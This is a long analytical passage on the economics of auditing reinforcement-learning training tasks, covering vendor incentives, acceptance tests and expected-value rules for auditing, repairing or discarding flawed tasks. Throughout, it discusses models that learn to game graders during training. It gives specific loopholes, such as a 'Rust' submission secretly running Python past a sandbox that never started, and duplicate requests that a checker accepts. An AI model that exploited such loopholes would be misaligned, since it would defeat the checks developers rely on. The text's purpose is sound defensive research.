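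The audit budget also has to be large enough. Checking a tenth of the passes left late gaming at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking a fifth left it below 0.3%. A developer that halves its audit budget could therefore lose nearly all the benefit. It can get some warning by grading a sample of rollouts thoroughly before the run and calculating whether the planned audit would encourage or discourage gaming overall. In 33 of 39 runs, this calculation correctly predicted whether gaming would persist.

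Less gaming did not clearly make the model better at programming. On new LeetCode problems, the model trained with the fewest-passes-first audit gamed at most 0.3% of its answers, compared with 49 to 62% after audits in random order. Li and colleagues found no detectable difference in how many problems it solved. On an arithmetic puzzle, the fewest-passes-first audit gave a gain of 5.3 percentage points over random order, in a single pair of runs.

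The models were also small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and each run lasted 40 steps. Training began from checkpoints that were already gaming in about a quarter of their rollouts, so the experiments test whether audits can stop gaming after it has started. They don't show whether the same budget would prevent gaming from starting, or whether it would return later. In both settings the stronger grader was cheap enough to use on every pass, so the limit on audits was artificial.

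Li and colleagues also assumed that the stronger grader is reliable. If it wrongly rejects the only correct rollout among 16, that rollout gets −3.75 instead of +3.75. Such mistakes would do the most damage on hard tasks, where correct solutions are rare and the method applies the stronger grader first. This is a real risk, because only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed Zhang's stronger ones were clearly wrong. A developer should measure how often the stronger grader rejects correct rollouts before heavily penalizing the ones it rejects.

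The cost depends on whether the stronger grader is a model or a person. In the earlier middle case, a task receives 48 rollouts over its life. If half of them pass and the developer checks a fifth of the passes, each task needs an average of 4.8 checks. A strong model at 25 cents per check would cost $1.20 per task. A person who spends 15 minutes on each check at $100 an hour would cost $120 per task, which is hard to justify except for the most expensive tasks.

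### Sharing the cost of an audit

When a vendor sells a task to several developers, it is usually cheapest for the vendor to audit it. Suppose a thorough audit with human review costs $100 per task, and five developers buy the same 1,000 tasks. Five separate audits would cost $500,000 in total, while one audit by the vendor would cost $100,000, or $20 per task for each buyer. An exclusive buyer pays the whole $100 per task, either directly or through the price, but it also pays four to five times as much for the task, so the audit is about 2% of the price in both cases.

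Many vendors have few customers to share the cost of an audit. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that almost all environment companies had fewer than 20 employees and focused on one to three customers. Even with a shared audit, buyers still need some checks of their own, because the vendor doesn't know how hard the tasks will be for a buyer's next model or how they will behave in the buyer's training software.

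Later buyers can save money by letting earlier buyers find the faults. In November 2026, ChinaTalk relayed reports that Chinese developers buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products are good. Vendors gain too, since selling a finished product again costs them almost nothing. An exclusive contract doesn't completely stop later buyers from benefiting, because a vendor that can't resell an environment can still avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds a similar one for a competitor.

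The first buyer therefore pays for lessons that help its rivals, though ChinaTalk doesn't measure how much later buyers save. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes advises them on construction. Another developer's purchase is weak evidence of quality, because that developer may have stopped using the tasks or repaired its own copies without telling the vendor.

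Waiting for others to test a task also uses up part of its useful life. The $1,000 task described earlier is useful for eight months, so a developer that waits three months loses $375 of its value to avoid paying $100 for an audit. Waiting makes little sense for a leading developer, but more sense for one with a weaker model.

### When the vendor has a reason not to report flaws

A vendor that finds a flaw can repair the task, replace it, lose the sale or say nothing. Saying nothing costs it money only if the buyer finds the flaw. Suppose the repair costs $100, the buyer examines 10% of the tasks and detects 80% of the flaws in them, and the vendor refunds $1,000 for each flaw found. Hiding a flaw then costs the vendor $80 on average, which is less than the repair.

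The contract can change this without a larger audit. If the buyer calculates the refund by applying the sample's flaw rate to the whole batch, each hidden flaw costs the vendor $800 on average. The threat of losing the next contract can have a similar effect if the buyer checks enough tasks to notice the flaws.

Buyers may not check enough. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai complains that vendors can present poor data as good "without much external audit scrutiny". The essay also describes large vendors that write a benchmark, sell the data needed to do well on it, and make the benchmark harder when models already score well, so that there still seems to be something to buy. The essay gives no figures, and seanzcai, who offers data appraisals, benefits when buyers distrust vendors. Still, it is a useful warning against treating a low pass rate as proof of quality.

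Vendors can under-report faults without meaning to. A vendor with a dozen employees may never have trained a large model on its own tasks, and some of the faults in Avalon-M1's environments appeared only in training.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test sets conditions that a batch must meet before the developer pays. For example, the developer could attack 50 random tasks from a batch of 500 and accept the batch if at most five are hackable. If the attack works on 5% of all 500 tasks, the batch passes 96% of the time. If it works on 20%, the batch passes 5% of the time. The test is much less decisive between those rates. At 10%, the batch passes 62% of the time.

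Reviewing the successful attempts would cost about $1,200 at the reading cost estimated earlier, or 0.2% of the price of the batch at $1,000 per task. The developer should choose the sample after delivery and keep the attack private, because otherwise the vendor could protect the tasks against that one attack. Both sides should also plan for several rounds. A founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against gaming.

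Attacking a task doesn't show whether it is fair, so someone also needs to try to solve it honestly. *Quality Assurance*, a guide from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, calls for a second person to work through each task at a normal pace, record the time and answer review questions. The task's author and the tester can split the payment for the task. A commercial buyer using this process should pay the tester the same whether or not the task passes, since a tester paid only for accepted tasks has a reason to approve them.

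### Common sandboxes and in-house teams

A buyer can skip some of the checking by supplying the sandbox. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic requires vendors in most fields to follow specific sandbox frameworks, mainly because managing many vendors separately is so much work. According to seanzcai, some developers go further and supply the whole environment, so the vendor provides only tasks, scoring rules and data.

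A common framework lets the buyer fix a fault once. General Reasoning changed its shared software so that a model could not resubmit an answer for a new grade, and 48 environments adopted that version. But a fault in a common framework can affect every task that uses it. In General Reasoning's first such case, the submission was a "Rust" server that secretly ran Python. The protection meant to stop such tricks had never worked. It failed to start, and the grader ran the submission without it and gave no warning. The developer should therefore test the framework by attempting something it is supposed to block.

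Building environments in-house removes the seller's reason to hide flaws. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave other reasons for doing so, including confidentiality and expertise in fields such as AI research. But a manager who rewards a team for the number of tasks it produces creates much the same incentive to hide flaws, so the people who approve tasks should not have production targets. In-house environments can also still have flaws. General Reasoning built the server and compiler environments itself, and both needed repairs after training had begun.

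## Dividing a budget between building and auditing: a worked expected-value model

On the assumptions used here, auditing a $1,000 task that will consume $2,400 of compute gains the developer about $101, even if gaming does no wider harm. Auditing a $200 task that will consume $50 of compute loses about $12 if there is no wider harm, and is worthwhile only if each flawed task does more than about $167 of such harm.

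Both figures come from a simple expected-value model that adds up what an audit costs and what it recovers on an average task. It isn't a published standard, and there doesn't seem to be one for training tasks. Published rules for similar decisions, such as whether a factory should inspect the parts it buys, are useful comparisons.

### The rule for auditing and repairing

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
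| b | Cost of building or buying a task |
| k | Compute the task will consume over its life |
| p | Share of tasks that are flawed |
| v | Value of training on a sound task, before subtracting compute |
| u | Value that remains in a flawed task |
| h | Harm from training on a flawed task |
| a | Cost of auditing a task |
| d | Share of flawed tasks that the audit catches |
| f | Share of sound tasks that the audit wrongly flags |
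| m | Cost of a false alarm |
| r | Cost of attempting a repair |
| s | Share of repairs that succeed |

Suppose the developer already owns the tasks. Without an audit, a sound task is worth v and a flawed one is worth u − h. Auditing costs a per task. A share (1 − p)·f of tasks are sound but flagged anyway, and each costs m. A share p·d are flawed and caught, and each costs r to repair. A successful repair raises the task's value from u − h to v, a gain of v − u + h.

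Auditing with repair therefore pays when

p·d·[s(v − u + h) − r] > a + (1 − p)·f·m

The rule doesn't include b or k because the developer has already spent b and will spend k on training whether or not it repairs the task. They affect the answer only through v, since a developer that pays more for a task and its compute presumably expects more from it.

### Two worked cases

The two cases differ only in the price of the task and its compute. The price range, the $2,400 figure and the flaw rate come from published sources. The other inputs are assumptions, though some have related evidence.

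| Input | Expensive case | Cheap case | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | $1,000 | $200 | Sourced: both are in the range Barber and Denain report |
| k | $2,400 | $50 | $2,400 is sourced from Erdil and colleagues, who sell tasks, and is probably high. $50 is assumed, close to the earlier middle case |
| p | 20% | 20% | Sourced: Zeng and colleagues report 22% for command-line tasks |
| v | $3,400 | $250 | Assumed: b + k, so a sound task just breaks even |
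| u | $1,700 | $125 | Assumed: half of v |
| h | $0 | $0 | Assumed as a starting point, since nobody has measured it |
| a | $5 | $5 | Assumed: model fees and a brief human review |
| d | 60% | 60% | Assumed: Rajan's two attackers caught at most 31% and 81% per run |
| f | 5% | 5% | Assumed |
| m | $100 | $100 | Assumed: an hour of an engineer's time |
| r | $100 | $100 | Assumed: Dan and colleagues' hours come to $84 per task at $100 an hour |
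| s | 60% | 60% | Assumed: repairs closed 30 of the 48 Terminal-Bench tasks that isolation had left hackable |

With these inputs, an audit of 1,000 tasks catches 120 of the 200 flawed ones and repairs 72 of them. It also raises 40 false alarms. The audit costs $5,000, the false alarms $4,000 and the repairs $12,000, for a total of $21,000.

In the expensive case, each repair recovers $1,700, so the 72 repairs recover $122,400 and the developer gains a net $101,400, or about $101 per task. In the cheap case, each repair recovers only $125, so the 72 repairs recover $9,000 and the developer loses a net $12,000.

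Dividing the $21,000 by 72 gives about $292 per successful repair in both cases. Auditing pays if a flaw costs the developer more than that, counting both lost learning and harm. A flaw in the cheap task loses $125 of learning, so auditing that task pays only if the harm exceeds about $167.

In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $100 million bad outcome came to $500 of harm per hackable task. Harm of $167 per hackable task corresponds to a chance of about 0.33%. Nobody knows whether the chance for an ordinary training run is higher or lower than that.

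The assumed false-alarm rate looks reasonable. With 40 false alarms and 120 real flaws, 25% of the flags are false, compared with 22.5% in Dan and colleagues' review and 21% in Rajan's first attack.

The model's assumed cost of confirming real flaws could be too low. The $5 audit covers a quick look at the flags, but an engineer may have to spend as long on a real flaw as on a false alarm. If confirming each real flaw costs another $100, the gain in the expensive case falls to $89, and the harm needed in the cheap case doubles to $333.

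### When discarding beats repairing

The developer can also discard a flawed task before training on it. It then saves the compute and avoids the harm, but loses whatever the model would still have learned. The gain from discarding a caught flawed task is

k + h − u

In the expensive case, this comes to $700 if there is no harm. Attempting a repair gains $920 on average, after its cost, so repair is better. But a failed repair leaves the harm in place, while discarding always removes it. Discarding beats repair when

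k + h − u > s(v − u + h) − r

which in the expensive case means a harm of more than $550. In the cheap case, discarding loses $75 per task if there is no harm, because the model would learn more from the flawed task than its compute costs. It becomes better than repair once the harm exceeds $125. Auditing cheap tasks in order to discard the flawed ones starts to pay at a harm of $150, slightly below the $167 needed with repair.

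If v equals b + k, u is half of v and there is no harm, then discarding a flawed task is better than training on it if the compute would cost more than the task did. So a developer has more reason to discard a flawed task the cheaper it was and the more compute it would need.

The developer can attempt a repair, check it, and discard the task if the repair failed, rather than choosing in advance whether to repair or discard. In the expensive case, this raises the gain from $101 to $135 per audited task.

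Discarding flagged tasks without investigating them is riskier, because the developer then loses a sound task with each false alarm. In the expensive case, replacing that task costs $1,000, ten times as much as checking the flag.

### The factory version of the rule

The closest published rule comes from manufacturing. Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) describes a criterion from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds

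cost of inspecting one part ÷ cost of accepting a defective one

Otherwise it should inspect none.

The rule for auditing tasks becomes almost the same if the audit catches every flaw (d = 1), raises no false alarms (f = 0) and leads only to successful repairs (s = 1). Auditing then pays when p exceeds a ÷ (v − u + h − r). In the expensive case, this threshold is 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for the imperfect audit assumed above. In the cheap case, it is exactly 20%, the assumed flaw rate. So if gaming does no harm and a repair still costs $100, even a perfect audit with perfect repairs would only break even on cheap tasks.

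Deming's rule depends on conditions that training tasks may not meet. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, the rule assumes that the factory tests the final product and that a defective part always makes it fail. A model that has learned to game its tasks may pass its final tests, so the developer might never discover the harm. Baudin calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. h is hard to estimate in much the same way.

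Inspecting either everything or nothing makes sense only if the parts are alike, because every inspection then has the same expected gain. A collection of tasks usually isn't uniform, so a developer should apply the rule separately to each batch. If half of a collection has a flaw rate of 39% and the other half 1%, the average is 20%, but auditing the cleaner half would lose money even in the expensive case.

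### The next dollar

An audit that pays for itself could still be a poor use of money if more tasks would bring a better return. The developer should spend its next dollar on auditing rather than on another task when

p·d·s(v − u + h) ÷ [a + (1 − p)·f·m + p·d·r] > [(1 − p)·v + p(u − h)] ÷ (b + k)

The left side is the value recovered per dollar of auditing, and the right side is the value per dollar of buying and training on new tasks, some of which will also be flawed.

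A dollar spent on new tasks returns $0.90 in both cases, while a dollar spent on auditing returns $5.83 in the expensive case and $0.43 in the cheap case. Suppose a developer owns 1,000 tasks and has another $21,000. Auditing all the tasks would recover $122,400 in the expensive case and $9,000 in the cheap case. The same money could instead buy about six more tasks in the expensive case, or buy and train on 84 more in the cheap case, and the new tasks would be worth $18,900 either way.

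If gaming does no harm, auditing gives a better return than building whenever a new task and its compute together cost more than about $525. A successful repair costs $292 and restores half of a task's value, so restoring the full value of one sound task costs $583. A new task brings 90% of that value on average, so the two returns are equal when it costs $525. This threshold doesn't depend on how much a sound task is worth, because doubling that value would double both returns.

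New tasks return less than a dollar per dollar spent because setting v equal to b + k ignores the flawed ones. The developer breaks even on the whole batch only if sound tasks are worth about 11% more than b + k. Using that higher value raises the gain from auditing in the expensive case from $101 to $115 and lowers the harm needed to justify auditing in the cheap case from $167 to $153.

### Diminishing returns to both

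A second audit of the same tasks finds fewer flaws, because the first has already caught the easiest. Rajan's first run with Sonnet 5.5 found 28 hackable tasks, and two more runs together added only seven. The next table covers repeated audits in the expensive case, assuming that each audit catches 60% of the flaws earlier ones missed and that other costs stay the same.

| Audit of the same 1,000 tasks | Flawed tasks caught | Gain per task | Return per dollar |
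|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | $101 | $5.83 |
| Second | 48 | $35 | $3.55 |
| Third | 19 | $9 | $1.79 |
| Fourth | 8 | −$2 | $0.80 |

The developer should stop after the third audit, because the fourth returns less than it costs and less than new tasks do. This calculation probably overestimates the value of repeating the same audit. Flaws that an attacker missed the first time are likely to be harder for it to find, so a different attacker is a better choice for the second audit.

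New tasks also become less valuable as the collection grows. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, later tasks were worth about a fifth as much as earlier ones. If v falls to a fifth of its original value in the expensive case and costs stay the same, a dollar spent on new tasks returns $0.18.

This also makes repairs less valuable. The model learns about as much from two repaired tasks as from one new sound task, so if it has little left to learn from another task, it has little to gain from a repair. The return on auditing in the expensive case falls from $5.83 to $1.17 per dollar. That is still 6.5 times the return on new tasks, but auditing barely pays for itself. The harm that a repair prevents doesn't shrink.

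Repairs may be more valuable than that if flawed tasks limit how good the model can get. Liu and colleagues' model never scored as high with weak tests as with stronger ones, even after many more training steps. More tasks with the same weakness might not have closed the gap.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how the best split between quantity and quality changes with the budget. They fine-tuned language models on labeled questions. The cheap labels came from a smaller model, contained errors, and cost a tenth as much as accurate ones. The table lists budgets as multiples of the price of one accurate label and shows results for their simplest method, which trains on the cheap labels first.

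| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The cheap labels were worth buying until the model had learned most of what it could from them, after which accurate labels added more per dollar. By analogy, a developer should buy more tasks while it has few, then spend more on quality once it has many. But Mallen and Belrose studied ordinary classification, where the model learns to copy the labels it gets. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to exploit the grader's errors, so relying on quantity could be more dangerous.

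An audit yields a better return when it targets the items most likely to be wrong. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) spent most of a labeling budget on new examples, trained a model on them, and used it to find the labels most likely to be wrong. They spent the rest relabeling those examples. On four language tasks, this matched or beat labeling each example several times or using algorithms designed to handle label errors. A developer could likewise start its audit with tasks whose scores look suspicious, such as those where many rollouts get exactly the same score.

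Li and colleagues formalize this idea for checks during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, if whole groups are chosen by their number of passes, starting with the fewest works at least as well as any other choice, because those checks are expected to reduce the reinforcement of gaming most. For a collection of tasks, the equivalent is ranking batches by expected gain per dollar of auditing. A developer with both kinds of task from the worked cases should audit the expensive ones first, and may never reach the cheap ones.

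### Which inputs reverse the answer

The table below changes one input at a time, except that v and u change whenever k does. The harm values are the three guesses discussed earlier, and $600 is Erdil and colleagues' compute estimate with the group size corrected to 16.

| Change | Gain, $1,000 task | Gain, $200 task | Harm needed for the $200 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $101 | −$12 | $167 |
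| p = 5% | $18 | −$11 | $583 |
| p = 50% | $269 | −$15 | $83 |
| d = 30% | $46 | −$11 | $292 |
| d = 80% | $138 | −$13 | $135 |
| k = $50 | $17 | −$12 | $167 |
| k = $600 | $37 | $8 | None |
| k = $2,400 | $101 | $73 | None |
| h = $50 | $105 | −$8 | – |
| h = $500 | $137 | $24 | – |
| h = $5,000 | $461 | $348 | – |

None of these changes reverses the answer for the $1,000 task. The flaw rate would have to fall below 1.8%, or the detection rate below 5%, to reverse it. Even free compute wouldn't, since auditing would still gain about $15 per task.

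If there is no harm, changing the flaw rate or the detection rate can't make the audit of the $200 task pay for itself. Catching more flaws increases the loss, because each attempted repair costs $100 and recovers only $75 on average. The audit starts to pay for itself if compute rises to $383 or harm reaches $167.

Raising k makes auditing look better only because v is assumed to rise with it. If the developer's compute costs more but the model learns no more, repairing a flaw is worth the same as before. Higher compute costs are a better argument for discarding flawed tasks than for repairing them, because discarding a task saves k.

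Changing one input at a time also makes auditing a $1,000 task look safer than it is. With $50 of compute and a flaw rate of 5%, the audit loses about $3. Neither value is extreme, since $50 is close to the middle estimate for compute and Rajan found flaw rates of 1.5% to 8% on three of the newer benchmarks.

The remaining value u matters about as much as any of these. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that tasks with weak tests lose about 31% of their value, rather than the assumed half. Auditing then gains $55 instead of $101 in the expensive case, and the harm needed to justify it in the cheap case rises to $214. If flawed tasks lose less than about 9% of their value and do no harm, auditing isn't worth its cost even in the expensive case. A task that no correct solution can pass has no value. If all the flaws were like that, auditing would gain $224 in the expensive case and lose only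 $3 in the cheap one.

Cheaper repairs would help the cheap case more than a better audit would. If a model writes the repair and a person spends 15 minutes checking it, r and m are both $25, and the audit of a $200 task breaks even even if harm is zero. For generated tasks, even 15 minutes of a person's time costs too much. A ten-cent task with $48 of compute loses about $24 if it is flawed, so repairing 7.2% of such tasks recovers about $1.73 per task. That is just above the $1.45 in fees that Zeng and colleagues paid to attack and repair each Terminal-Bench task automatically.

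Automatic repair can also damage sound tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares ways of checking web environments generated for training. Rule-based checks were precise but missed many defects. A single check by a language model found more, but also led to more repairs of things that weren't broken. If one false alarm in ten ends with a repair that makes a sound task impossible, the expensive case loses another $14 per task, compared with the $4 that all the false alarms cost in the original calculation.

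### When tasks share a fault

The rule assumes that each flaw needs its own repair, but flaws in shared code or templates are much cheaper to fix. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* describes an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which models operate simulated everyday apps. In one task, the model has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The grader checks that each request exists but doesn't count them, so it accepts a run that sends one twice.

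The same fault appeared in all three tasks built from that template, and a similar one appeared in all three tasks built from a template for queuing songs. So six of the 48 tasks examined were flawed, but they needed only two repairs. One added check per template rejected all six duplicates and still accepted every correct run.

Shared templates can reverse the answer in the cheap case. Suppose three $200 tasks share a template, and 20% of templates are flawed. The developer audits one task from each template and repairs the template if the audit finds a flaw. A successful repair now recovers $375 instead of $125, while the costs of the audit, the false alarms and the repair stay the same. The developer gains $6 per template, or $2 per task, even if the flaw would cause no harm. If ten tasks share the template and the developer audits three of them, the gain is about $95 per template, assuming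 each audit has an independent 60% chance of finding the flaw. The audits may not be independent, because an attacker that misses a flaw in one task may well miss it in the others.

Repair costs even less per task when more tasks share the faulty code. Dan and colleagues found that a program for reading test results had assigned some results to the wrong files in 47 tasks. If fixing the program cost $100, the repair would cost about $2 per task. A developer should group its tasks by shared code before deciding that they are too cheap to audit.

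A shared fault doesn't always do more harm. The duplicate payment request earns the same reward as the correct run, so training neither favors nor discourages it. The harm is probably much smaller than from a shortcut that earns rewards the model couldn't otherwise get.

### When harm isn't proportional to the number of flaws

The rule divides harm equally among flawed tasks, which is wrong if the full harm occurs whenever the number of flawed tasks exceeds some threshold. The audit in the worked cases repairs 72 of the 200 flawed tasks and leaves 128. If the threshold is 50, this audit prevents none of the harm, although the rule gives a benefit of 72 times h.

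Three audits would catch 187 of the 200 flawed tasks. At the same repair success rate, about 75 repairs would fail, leaving 88 flawed tasks, including the 13 that the audits missed. If the developer discarded the tasks with failed repairs, only those 13 would remain. When harm might depend on a threshold, discarding these tasks could matter more than the modest savings in compute suggest.

Theory gives reasons to expect such thresholds. Moya and colleagues analyze how the share of accepted answers that are gamed changes during training. Gamed answers push that share up, with a strength proportional to the share itself. Rewarding correct answers can raise or lower it, depending on how similarly the model treats the two kinds of answer. Suppose rewarding correct answers reduces gaming with a strength of 0.1, and the pressure from gamed answers equals their share. Gaming then shrinks if it starts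 below 10% of accepted answers and grows if it starts above that. The real strengths change as the model learns, so a developer can't treat the threshold as fixed.

Li and colleagues' experiments also show that a small change in the audit rate can matter a lot. Checking a tenth of the passes failed to stop gaming, but checking a fifth succeeded. They also tried a much heavier penalty at the lower rate. Gaming fell to 2.0% of rollouts around steps 16 to 20, but rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40, and reached 44.9% within ten more steps when they extended the run. A developer who measured the result at step 20 would have concluded that the cheaper audit worked.

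So the rule is most reliable when lost learning alone justifies the audit, as in the expensive case. When the answer depends on h, as it does for cheap tasks, the developer should also consider whether the audit will remove enough flaws to change what the model learns.

### When the trained model keeps improving

The model assumes a fixed flaw rate of 20%, but a stronger attacker will find more flaws in the same tasks. It will also defeat some repairs that stopped a weaker one, which lowers s. In the expensive case, auditing is still worth the money as long as at least about 10% of repairs hold.

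New flaws are a reason to audit again. Suppose a later model can hack another 30% of the $1,000 tasks. A second audit with an attacker of similar strength would gain about $157 per task, more than the first audit did. If the tasks have lost half their value by then, it would gain about $65. The developer should compare the cost of a new audit with what the tasks are still worth, not with what it originally paid for them.

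It can also use a stronger attacker from the start. Stronger attackers cost more, mainly because people have more successful attempts to read. At the earlier estimate of about $24 per task for this reading, the expensive case would still gain at least $77, even if the stronger attacker found no additional flaws. The cheap case would lose another $24 per task, so using the stronger attacker there makes more sense only on a sample of tasks and on code that many tasks share.
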